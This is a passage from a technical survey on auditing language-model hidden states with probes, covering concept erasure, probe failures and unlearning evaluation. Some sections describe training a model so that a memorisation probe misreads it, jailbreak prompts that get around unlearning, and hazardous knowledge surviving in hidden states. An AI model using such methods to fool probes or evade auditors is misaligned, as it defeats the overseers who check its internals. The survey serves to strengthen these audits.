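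The difference is large in practice. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech tags from BERT, twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a linear classifier could still beat guessing the most common tag, while LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. Much of the advantage comes from targeting the means. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that a single projection along the difference in means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed words' nearest neighbours less.

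### Equal means but separable classes

Suppose class A has hidden states (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B has (1, −1) and (−1, 1), all equally common. Both classes have mean (0, 0), so LEACE has nothing to remove. A logistic probe gives every state a probability of 0.5. But the product h₁h₂ is 1 in class A and −1 in class B, so a small nonlinear network can separate the classes perfectly.

Even a straight line can beat guessing here. Calling a state A if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1, and B otherwise, gets three of the four right, though fitting a logistic probe will not produce this line because w = 0 has a lower loss. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers convex losses such as the logistic loss, but not accuracy. An auditor who reports LEACE's guarantee should therefore state it in terms of loss.

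Some methods target nonlinear probes. *Shielded Representations* (2023) describes a version of INLP that projects each hidden state using the gradient of a neural network. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier and still preserve the rest of the hidden state, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose. Earlier methods targeted kernel classifiers, like the one Gonen and Goldberg used, but erasing what one kernel classifier could read did not reliably stop classifiers with other kernels.

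### Equal overall but unequal within a profession

Means can be equal over a whole dataset and still differ within parts of it. Suppose 80% of the women and 20% of the men in a dataset are nurses, and everyone else is a surgeon. A linear score averages 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, regardless of gender, so it averages 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. To make these averages equal while keeping nurses one point above surgeons, an eraser has to lower women's scores by 0.6 relative to men in the same profession. Anyone who knows a person's profession can then use the score to predict their gender.

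He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved in general that if an attribute is correlated with the task, the attribute's class means can't be equal both overall and within each task label unless the hidden states lose their linear information about the task. They tested LEACE on image models' representations of chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the stronger of a linear and a nonlinear classifier detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.870 before erasure and 0.771 after. The linear classifier alone still reached 0.606 after erasure. Erasure also lowered a linear probe's AUROC for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731.

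This may also explain a result from Belrose and colleagues' test on biographies. They measured how differently a classifier treated women and men in the same profession. Erasing gender with LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the profession classifier on the erased states raised it to 0.158. LEACE equalised the means for women and men overall, while the gap is measured within each profession. As with Orgad and colleagues' debiased encoders, retraining the last layer revealed bias that the first measurement had missed.

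### Probes that use the wrong feature

INLP and adversarial removal both assume that a probe for gender responds to gender. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this assumption can be false even when the probe needs only gender information. The proof is for max-margin probes, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples.

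They illustrate it with a hidden state that has one coordinate for profession, p, and one for gender, g. Here is a version with four people:

| Person | p | g | p + g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Woman 2 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Man 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Man 2 | 1 | −3 | −2 |

A clean probe, which uses only g, classifies everyone correctly, and the nearest people are at distance 1 from its boundary. A probe with weights (1, 1) also classifies everyone correctly, and everyone is at distance 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 from its boundary. The max-margin probe is therefore the one that gives profession as much weight as gender. Profession isn't correlated with gender across the dataset. It predicts gender only for woman 1 and man 1, the two people closest to the clean probe's boundary, but by the lemma this is enough for the max-margin probe to use it.

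INLP then removes the wrong direction. Projecting out (1, 1) changes p to (p − g)/2. Suppose a profession classifier used only p and so ignored gender. Woman 1 and man 2 have the same profession, with p = 1, but after the projection her score is 0 and his is 2, so a fair classifier has become unfair. Further rounds can make this worse, because each one shortens the hidden states, and enough rounds may reduce them to zero.

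LEACE avoids the mistake in this example. The difference between the class means is (0, 4), which lies along the gender coordinate, so LEACE changes (p, g) to (p, −p) and leaves profession intact. If more of the women had p = 1, the difference would also have a profession component, and LEACE would damage profession too, as it damaged the diagnosis in the X-ray study.

Kumar and colleagues proved that, in adversarial removal, two encoders can leave the adversary with the same accuracy even though only one of them has removed gender. The encoder that keeps some gender information can give the profession classifier a larger margin, and training then favours that encoder. Under a further assumption about which examples lie near the boundaries, it also has the lower combined loss.

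These proofs assume that the hidden state is frozen, that separate coordinates hold the task and the concept, and that the concept's coordinates alone can separate the classes perfectly. These assumptions should all make a clean probe easier to learn, so they strengthen the case that clean probes are hard to get. The proofs also assume a max-margin loss, which is more restrictive. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if the classes are separable, the weights are not penalized and training continues indefinitely, but a probe with a penalty may behave differently.

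The correlation near the boundary matters most. Adding a woman at (−1, 1) and a man at (1, −1) to the table makes (0, 1) the best probe again. Kumar and colleagues proved that the lemma's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient when a single coordinate represents the concept. An auditor therefore can't guarantee a clean probe by balancing a dataset overall. The table was already balanced, and the two added people helped because they were close to the boundary.

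Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments that did not impose these assumptions. They trained clean classifiers on data in which the concept never varied, so removing the concept should have had no effect. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". INLP reduced this classifier to guessing whenever contradiction and negation were at all correlated in the data used to fit the probes. Amnesic probing takes a drop in performance after erasure as evidence that a model used the concept, so it would have wrongly indicated that this classifier used negation words.

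Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. In an artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words, and INLP was used to remove sentence length. The two labels matched on 80% of the examples. By the time accuracy began to fall, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's probabilities by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before INLP.

Adversarial training reduced reliance on negation words but did not eliminate it. On two Twitter datasets, it made no significant difference to reliance on the author's gender or race. Kumar and colleagues measured reliance by accuracy on examples where the usual correlation fails, because a probe's score would have been ambiguous. If gender and profession labels match on 80% of examples, a probe can predict gender with 80% accuracy from a hidden state that represents only profession, so 80% accuracy after training wouldn't show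 whether the state still represents gender.

### Accuracy below chance

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), Rupa and Andy used a probe for memorisation as both an audit and a training target. They paired passages that a language model could recite, such as the MIT software licence, with paraphrases that it could not. They fitted a logistic probe on all pairs but one, tested it on the remaining pair, and repeated this for each pair. High accuracy would mean that hidden states contain a general sign of memorisation.

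They then trained the model to remove that sign. At each chosen layer, the loss penalised

(w·(h_memorised − h_paraphrase))²,

where w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. They refitted w regularly as the model changed, and added an ordinary prediction loss to preserve the model's other abilities. After this training, new probes tested on left-out pairs were often wrong much more than half the time. For GPT-2 Medium, Rupa and Andy instead deleted two directions from the hidden states while the model ran, with a similar result.

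| Model | Accuracy of new probe | Accuracy with the answers swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Small test model | 0.189 | 0.811 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.107 | 0.893 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.061 | 0.939 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.417 | 0.583 |

An accuracy of 0.107 shows that the probe can still detect the sign of memorisation. The two classes are balanced, so if the probe's answers had nothing to do with the labels, its accuracy would be close to 0.5. With only two classes, a probe that is reliably wrong is as informative as one that is reliably right, because anyone can swap its answers. With 12 cities, a probe that is always wrong rules out just one city each time. Elazar and Goldberg had already counted a gender classifier's score of 7.2 points below 50% as a leak.

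Rupa and Andy recommend reporting the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy. That number is never below 0.5, so its chance level is higher than 0.5. With seven pairs, an uninformative probe averages 0.656. For Pythia-70M, they took the highest corrected accuracy over layers 2 to 6 and found that it exceeded 0.929 in 5% of cases when the labels were shuffled. The 0.893 in the table is below that threshold. A separate set of probes on the same kind of model scored 0.000, or 1.000 when swapped, which is much stronger evidence. The Mistral-7B result is weak because it rests on only five pairs and is already close to 0.5.

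Rupa and Andy explain these scores by saying that the training reversed the direction the probe reads. But they fitted new probes after the training, and a new probe would have learned the reversed direction, so a simple reversal can't account for the scores. The scores could instead come from testing each probe on pairs left out when fitting it. Suppose that along some direction, the memorised passage differs from its paraphrase by +2 in one pair and by −1 in each of two others, so the average difference is zero. Without the first pair, the average is −1, so a probe learns that memorised passages score lower and gets the first pair wrong. Without either of the others, the average is +0.5, so the probe learns the opposite and is wrong again. Accuracy is therefore zero, even though memorised passages don't consistently differ from their paraphrases in either direction.

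Training that pushes the class means together could produce this pattern. A score below chance would then show that the hidden states still carry information about the labels of these pairs, but not that a general sign of memorisation has survived. To check for a general sign, an auditor would need to test memorised passages that Rupa and Andy's training never used.

### Probes kept out of training

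Elazar and Goldberg showed how much new examples can matter. When they fitted and tested their classifier for race on tweets that the network had never seen, accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. He and colleagues separated the data more strictly in a study of celebrity photographs. They used some people to fit LEACE, others to train the classifiers that tried to recover an attribute, and a third group to test them. The results cover 85 pairs of attributes and four image models:

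| Test after LEACE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, fitted and tested on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear probe, new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Nonlinear probe, new people | 0.863–0.903 |

The score of exactly 0.5 follows from the theorem, whatever else the hidden states contained. The linear probe did slightly better on new people because LEACE estimates the class means from a finite sample, so the means are not quite equal in other data. Most of the remaining information was nonlinear.

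The result also depends on which token positions the probe reads. Rupa and Andy's training changed the states at the last token of each passage. When they averaged the hidden states over all positions, a new linear probe on Pythia-70M scored between 0.914 and 0.955 at layers 3 to 5. They then trained the model against averaged states, and a new linear probe scored only between 0.548 and 0.568 at those layers. The best of eight kinds of classifier still scored between 0.702 and 0.789 there, though this is weak evidence with so few passages. Accuracy at the last layer was back at 0.929.

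An auditor therefore needs probes that played no part in training. At a minimum, the auditor should fit a new probe of the same kind, which was enough to expose the leaks in Elazar and Goldberg's networks. The auditor should also withhold some examples, token positions and at least one nonlinear classifier from the developer until training has finished.

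## Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe can show that a debiased model still encodes gender, but not that gender affects the model's decisions. Barez and colleagues point out that later layers may never use a property that a probe decodes from an earlier one.

### Properties that cannot help

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that are useless for their task. The task was to judge whether one sentence in a MultiNLI pair follows from the other. They trained networks only on pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equal number of random MultiNLI pairs, in which tense varied. They repeated the experiment with pairs whose subjects were all singular, and again with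 pairs whose objects were all singular.

They then probed each network with new sentences that differed in the property. These are the results for a network that averages its hidden states over the sentence (figures are probe accuracy in percent, and guessing gives 50):

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property varied | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | Random word vectors, property varied | Random word vectors, property constant |
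|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Across four network designs with pretrained vectors, keeping the property constant during training lowered the probe's accuracy by at most 2.6 points. The probe had a hidden layer of 200 units, so these scores don't show that the property is linearly decodable, but the comparison between the two kinds of training is still fair. Most of the information evidently came from the pretrained word vectors, and training on the task didn't penalize keeping it. Similarly, a language model already encodes a great deal from pretraining before safety tuning begins, and much of this may survive tuning whether or not the tuned model uses it.

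Networks can also pick up useless information during training. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on an artificial task, deciding whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted the letter c at random into half the strings. A probe could detect the c well above chance, even though the task didn't require it. Networks with fewer hidden units encoded the c less clearly but did the task equally well, so spare capacity may partly explain why networks encode it.

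### Erasing a property and measuring the effect

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether BERT uses the properties that probes find. They used INLP to erase one property at a time from BERT's last hidden states. They then passed the altered states to BERT's word-prediction layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

Any large change to a hidden state can harm predictions, so they also erased the same number of random directions. A property counts as used only if erasing it does more damage than the random control. BERT could see the words it had to predict, so its accuracy before erasure was 94% (all figures except the number of directions are percentages):

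| Property | Directions erased | Probe accuracy before erasure | Most common label | Word accuracy, property erased | Word accuracy, random directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
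| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that was decodable but unused. Probes found them easily, yet erasing them slightly improved word prediction. But erasing broad parts of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while the random control lowered it by less than 5.

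Elazar and colleagues also concluded that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with a property's importance, since the rank correlation across the six properties was about 0.09 in size (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to support such a general conclusion, because even a correlation of 0.8 would not be significant. Raw accuracy is also a poor measure of decodability here, because guessing gives 86% for named entities and 11% for grammatical roles. If we subtract the guessing rate from each probe's accuracy, the rank correlation with the loss in word accuracy becomes 0.77. The loss also follows the number of erased directions exactly, from 738 down to 22, so ranking the properties by it would be a mistake. Elazar and colleagues give a similar warning.

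The result for phrase boundaries applies only to the last layer. In a version of the experiment that hid the word BERT had to predict, the researchers also erased properties from earlier layers. Erasing phrase starts hurt BERT's predictions most at layers 5 and 7, though the effect was small. A model may therefore use a property in its middle layers and still encode it in the last layer without using it there. An auditor should run the erasure test at several layers before calling a property unused.

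### When erasure damages something else

BERT's hidden states have only 768 dimensions, so erasing 738 directions leaves only 30, with little information of any kind. Elazar and colleagues checked for such damage by giving the true labels back to the model and retraining its output layer. Word accuracy returned to at least 92.7% for five properties but only to 73.8% for grammatical roles, so erasing the roles had evidently removed other information too. Kumar and colleagues proved that INLP can also remove the wrong feature.

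Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with more precise methods. Mean projection deletes, for each label, the direction from the average of all other states to the average of the states with that label. Both it and LEACE removed between 12 and 45 directions, compared with 240 to 779 for INLP. Each cell gives BERT's word accuracy after erasing the property, followed by its accuracy after erasing as many random directions (in percent):

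| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of the three cases, so the test gave no evidence that BERT used grammatical roles or detailed parts of speech. The other two methods show that it probably used both, but much less than the original experiment suggested. With LEACE, erasing grammatical roles lowers performance by 7 points instead of 85. The figures come from single runs, though these gaps are large.

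*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores an erasure method on how completely it removes the property and how well it preserves everything else, then takes the harmonic mean of the two scores. A method that changes nothing gets an overall score of zero despite perfect preservation, because it removes none of the property.

Incomplete erasure can make a property look unused when it isn't. INLP and LEACE remove only what linear classifiers can detect, so later layers, which are nonlinear, can recover the property from what remains. When Elazar and colleagues erased broad parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers still came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. An auditor who sees no change in output should also probe the later layers to check that the property stayed erased.

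A property can also share directions with other abilities. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports informative probes in two models that handle text and images, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Intervening along the probe's direction had a selective effect of 33 percentage points in Chameleon-7B and no significant effect in BAGEL. Removing 16 directions from BAGEL also had no selective effect, which the paper attributes to the information being entangled with the model's general abilities.

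### Which part of a probe matters

A model that uses a probe's direction may not use everything the probe responds to. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as the model followed instructions to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe's weights, and separately by how strongly a small change in each one affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

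Deleting 16 features that ranked highly on both lists reversed the model's answer to 13% of the statements, and deleting 54 reversed 27%. Deleting features that ranked highly only for the probe reversed about 6%, and deleting random features reversed 1%. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only features. The probe-only features therefore had some effect on answers, but less than their weight in the probe would suggest.

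Probes sometimes find what a model uses. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe for singular and plural subjects to adjust a language model's hidden states. The adjustment made little difference on ordinary text but improved the model's choice of verb in sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement.

### Giving the hidden states to the original model

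For a fact in a forget set, an auditor can use the original model, instead of a trained classifier, to read the unlearned model's hidden states. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) bases its Unlearning Depth Score on this idea. Activation patching replaces a model's hidden states at one layer with states from another run, then runs the remaining layers as usual. If the original model can still produce the answer from the unlearned model's states, those states probably retain the knowledge.

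The method has two stages and requires a never-taught reference. In both stages the original model receives a question and its correct answer, and Lee and colleagues record the log-probability of each token in the key part of the answer, such as a name. In stage one they patch in the reference's states at layer l, at the positions that predict those tokens, and measure the average loss:

D_ref(l) = average of (log p_original − log p_patched).

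A large D_ref(l) means that the original model's states at that layer contain knowledge the reference lacks. They keep only the layers where it exceeds 0.05. Stage two repeats the measurement with the unlearned model's states, which gives D_unl(l). The score for one question is

score = Σ D_ref(l) × r(l) / Σ D_ref(l), with r(l) = D_unl(l) / D_ref(l), limited to the range 0 to 1.

Both sums run over the layers that stage one kept, so layers with more of the knowledge affect the score more. A score of 0 means the unlearned model's states work as well as the original's, and 1 means they do at least as much damage as the reference's. The model's overall score is the average over questions.

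In one example, the developer had used DPO to train the model to reply that it didn't know the answer, which was "historical fiction". At layer 13, the reference's states lowered the log-probability by 1.299, which cuts a typical token's probability to 27% of its original value. The unlearned model's states lowered it by only 0.299, to 74%, so r = 0.23. The overall score was 0.209. A comparable score based on the logit lens was 0.801 and indicated complete erasure from layers 7 to 13. Lee and colleagues explain that training had changed the format of the middle layers' states, so the output matrix could no longer read them directly, although the original model's later layers still could.

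They compared 20 measures on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using the TOFU benchmark. To test accuracy, they calculated how well each measure separated 30 models trained with the forget set from 30 trained without it. To test stability, they quantised 150 unlearned models from eight methods, and separately fine-tuned them on the forget set for one pass. A measure loses points if quantisation changes its value, or if fine-tuning changes it by a different amount than in the reference. The overall figure is the harmonic mean of accuracy and stability:

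| Measure | AUROC | Stability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.971 | 0.932 | 0.951 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.879 | 0.902 |
| Extraction strength (how little of an answer the model needs in order to complete it) | 0.891 | 0.859 | 0.875 |
| Truth ratio (relative probability of right and wrong answers) | 0.947 | 0.379 | 0.542 |
| ROUGE (word overlap with the right answer) | 0.722 | 0.333 | 0.456 |
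| CKA (similarity between two models' representations) | 0.648 | 0.026 | 0.051 |

None of the 20 measures was a linear probe, so the comparison doesn't show whether the new score is better than a refitted probe with good controls. But the score can detect differences that don't appear in a model's outputs. One model that had learned to reply "I don't know" scored 0.624 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on every other type, including names and book titles.

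The original model's later layers act much like a transferred probe here. They can still work after some changes of format, but a large enough rotation could make intact knowledge look erased. A badly damaged model would also score close to 1, since the formula caps r at 1, so Lee and colleagues recommend checking general ability. The score also requires a reference model that was never taught the knowledge, although stage two alone ranked the 150 models almost identically (rank correlation 0.994).

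*TULIP* (2026), a paper on unlearning, raises a deeper objection to patching. If the receiving model has already learned a fact, its later layers may supply the answer even if the patched state doesn't contain it. Stage one partly guards against this by dropping any layer where the original model can answer just as well from the reference's states. But the unlearned model was made from the original, so its states may cue the original's later layers better than the reference's do, even without containing the answer. *TULIP* instead patches states into a model that never learned the fact, so any answer must come from the patched state.

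### Inspecting the weights

Patching examines the hidden states for particular prompts. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked for knowledge in the weights themselves. (They published the work in 2025 as *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*.) Part of each layer adds a weighted sum of stored vectors to the hidden state,

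m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ.

The vectors v are weights, so they stay the same for every prompt, while the coefficients m depend on the prompt. Multiplying a vector by the output matrix shows which tokens it promotes. One vector in Llama 2 promotes "Harry", "Pot", "Hog" and "Row", so Hong and colleagues called it a concept vector for Harry Potter.

Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B each have 352,256 such vectors. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4 to find promising ones and reviewed the best by hand. They then added random noise to each candidate and kept it only if the model's answers changed substantially for that concept but not for others. This left 285 concept vectors. They applied several unlearning methods to the concepts and compared the 200 tokens each vector promoted most before and after. They also measured how closely the new answers matched the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama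 2:

| Method | Overlap in promoted tokens | Match with original answers, target concept | Match with original answers, other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| DPO | 0.983 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| MEMIT, which edits selected weights | 0.725 | 0.087 | 0.379 |
| Noise and further training on the concept vector alone | 0.022 | 0.462 | 0.534 |

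Gradient difference, DPO and NPO greatly changed the answers but left the concept vectors almost intact. They also changed answers about other concepts nearly as much, so part of the effect was general damage. Altering only the concept's vector, one of hundreds of thousands in the model, roughly halved the match with the original answers. Some knowledge of the concept remained, so it must also be stored elsewhere.

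An intact vector affects the output only when its coefficient is large enough. On ten concepts, the average coefficient was 2.50 in the original model, 2.14 after gradient difference and 1.42 after DPO. The 14% reduction from gradient difference seems too small to explain such a large change in answers, so the method probably also interfered with other parts of the model. Two jailbreak prompts, written to get around the unlearning, raised the coefficient to about 3.1 after gradient difference and 2.1 after DPO. They raised it in the original model too, so they may simply emphasize the concept, which would raise the coefficient in any model. Hong and colleagues chose concepts that each had a clear vector of their own, so the results may not hold for knowledge spread over many vectors.

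### When unused information matters

Suppose an auditor finds that a recruitment model encodes gender, but that erasing this information doesn't change the model's decisions. If the model won't be changed and users see only its decisions, the encoding is a minor concern. The auditor should still test unusual and adversarial prompts, because information that doesn't affect the model's ordinary answers may affect its answers to those prompts.

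The finding is much more serious if the developer plans to release the weights or let customers fine-tune the model. Orgad and colleagues found with debiased encoders that a new final layer can start using gender information that the old one ignored. Facts that training was meant to remove carry the same risk. To test for it, Deeb and Roger propose retraining the model on some of those facts and checking whether it recovers others that can't be guessed from them.

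Someone who can read the hidden states doesn't need to retrain the model. If a company shares them with a client as numerical summaries of job applications, the client can train a classifier to predict each applicant's gender, whether or not the original model used gender. The accuracy of an ordinary probe on new applicants directly estimates how much the client could learn.

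## Unlearning that changes answers but not hidden states

An early example of probing an unlearned language model comes from *The WMDP Benchmark*, the 2024 paper that introduced RMU. Its multiple-choice questions cover knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or computer attack. The researchers fitted a linear probe at every layer to predict which of the four options was correct. They trained the probes on half of the biology and computer security questions and tested them on the other half. RMU had lowered the biology accuracy of one model, Zephyr-7B, from 65.5% to 29.3%, and the probes scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers concluded that RMU had done more than hide the knowledge. (They first called the method CUT, and it pushed hidden states from those of a self-described expert towards those of a novice, rather than in a random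 direction.)

That conclusion was too strong, partly because RMU trains directly on hidden states. The questions are also about very different facts, so one probe can succeed on new questions only if the model works out which option is right and encodes the choice in a similar way each time. A model that no longer works out the right option would fail the test even if its hidden states still held the facts. RMU also damaged related knowledge, cutting Zephyr-7B's accuracy on a general exam's virology questions from 52.4% to 22.9%. When the researchers fine-tuned an unlearned Mistral-7B on computer security text, it regained its performance on the security questions.

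Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, got the opposite result with a different model. Eldan and Russinovich had fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat in 2023 on text that replaced the names and terms of the Harry Potter books with generic ones. When the model continued passages about Harry Potter, it scored 77% lower than the original for familiarity with the books. Lynch and colleagues used GPT-4 to create 1,239 two-option trivia questions, and fitted a linear probe to the last token's hidden state at every layer. When the wrong options were easy to rule out, the probes were as accurate on the unlearned model as on the original, and more accurate than the original model's own answers, but with more plausible wrong options, they did slightly worse on the unlearned model.

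In this case, training had hardly hidden the model's knowledge. The model answered the trivia questions about as well as the original, and it did better when it had to write short answers. Training had mainly stopped it from using Harry Potter vocabulary in stories, which it doesn't need to do to choose between A and B. The easy questions are also weak evidence about hidden states, because their wrong options were less related to the books, so a probe could do well by picking whichever option sounded more like Harry Potter. The two models differed on the harder questions, which are a better test.

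### An output layer that ignores a direction

The theorem by Reisizadeh and colleagues, that the hidden state can contain information the output doesn't reflect, applies to the last layer and the single token the model generates from it. It uses a direction v of length 1 and a number ε that measures how strongly the output layer responds to v. Suppose moving the hidden state one unit along v raises the logits for Dhaka, Beijing and Toronto by 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9. All three changes are within 0.1 of 2, so ε is 0.1. The softmax cancels the shared 2, so the odds of Dhaka over Toronto rise by a factor of only e^0.2, or 1.22.

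Let μ be the average position along v of the hidden states that go with a given answer, and let τ² be the variance of the noise around that average. The theorem gives two bounds:

information about the answer in the hidden state ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²),

information about the answer in the output, given the prompt ≤ ε² Var(μ).

N(μ) is a measure of spread called entropy power, which equals the variance when μ is normally distributed. With a variance of 4, τ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, the hidden state carries at least 0.80 nats of information about the answer, and the output carries at most 0.04 nats. The lower bound doesn't depend on ε, so changing the output layer can hide the answer without removing any of this information from the hidden state.

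The assumptions behind these bounds are hard to meet. The proof requires normally distributed noise that is independent of both the prompt and the answer, but in a real network the prompt determines the hidden state, so there is no such noise. Once the prompt is known, the token a model samples also gives no further information about the right answer, even if the model always answers correctly. The upper bound would therefore hold trivially for the original model too. If the answer comes from a finite list, such as 12 cities, N(μ) is zero and the lower bound guarantees nothing.

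The case where ε is exactly 0 doesn't need these assumptions, because the softmax then cancels any shift along v completely.

### A decoder for every layer

To test real methods, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a separate decoder on the hidden states of each layer. Each decoder started as a copy of the unlearned model's output matrix. The researchers froze the rest of the model, trained each decoder to produce the correct answers to 80% of the forget-set questions, and tested it on the other 20%. TOFU has 400 such questions about 20 invented authors, so they trained on 320 and tested on 80. Each decoder wrote answers one token at a time, and a separate language model judged whether each answer implied the correct one.

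On TOFU, the decoders for most unlearning methods recovered more correct answers from the hidden states than the unlearned models gave. The second test used MUSE-News, a benchmark of BBC articles. Given the start of an article from the forget set, most of the unlearned models reproduced little of the rest, but decoders at several layers recovered a substantial part of it. On factual questions about the articles, only decoders at the final layers did better than the models' own answers. Asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, three unlearned models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but decoders at layer 28 produced the right answer, 2005, for all three.

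RMU gave the most surprising result. It had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy of the methods compared on WMDP's biology questions, at 31.2% against 41.6% for SimNPO (a simpler version of NPO) and 42.5% for NPO. But when the decoders had to write out their answers, they recovered much more from the RMU model than from the others.

The WMDP paper's linear probes had found almost nothing in RMU models. A decoder also multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and applies a softmax, as a linear probe with one class for each token would, so linearity can't explain the different results. The WMDP probe had to predict the letter of the right option, while the decoder had to write out the answer and could use the hidden state at each new token. The decoder was also much larger. For Llama 2 7B, the model used for MUSE-News, its matrix has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, about 131 million. A direct comparison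 would fit both kinds of probe to the same RMU model and facts, but Reisizadeh and colleagues relied on the WMDP paper's linear probe results.

### What a never-taught model would have scored

Reisizadeh and colleagues ran their decoders on the original and unlearned models, but not on a model that was never taught the material, and they didn't train decoders on control labels. So we can't tell from their results how much of a decoder's score came from knowledge that survived unlearning. For example, a model that had never read the article might well guess the year of the stag party correctly, because Elton John and David Furnish entered a civil partnership in December 2005.

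Never-taught models can score surprisingly well on these benchmarks. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, measured how closely models' continuations matched the real articles and how many words of the correct answers they produced:

| Model | Match with articles | Match with answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 |
| Never-taught | 20.8 | 33.1 |

Any two news articles share common words and phrases, so even a model that has never seen an article scores 20.8. The unlearned models in Reisizadeh and colleagues' study often scored far lower, with 0.3 for NPO and 0 for SAM, a version of NPO designed to resist relearning. If a decoder scored 20 on the SAM model's hidden states, this would look like a large amount of hidden knowledge compared with the output score of 0, even though a model that has never seen the article scores slightly higher without a decoder.

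The decoder also has an advantage over the model's own output layer, because it has just been trained on 80% of the forget-set answers. If the team split the TOFU questions at random, nearly every author in the test set also appeared in training. A decoder that had learned that an author was Japanese and wrote about leadership could then guess the author's birthplace or the subject of a book. Reisizadeh and colleagues don't describe a split grouped by author. The MUSE scores are also imprecise, because only 20 of the 100 factual questions were used for testing.

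Running the same decoder on a never-taught model would show how well it could do by these routes. A suitable control task would swap complete sets of answers between authors before training. The decoder could then succeed on the held-out questions only by using links among one author's answers, which real authors' facts would also contain, and the auditor could use its score to calculate selectivity. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which probes found the correct answer in ordinary models that had given a wrong one, so the auditor should also measure the gap between hidden states and output in the original and never-taught models.

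Some comparisons in the study are useful even without a never-taught model. All the unlearned models started from the same original and got the same kind of decoder, so guessing alone is unlikely to explain a large difference between two of them. The results are therefore evidence that RMU preserves more decodable knowledge than NPO, but weaker evidence of how much either preserves.

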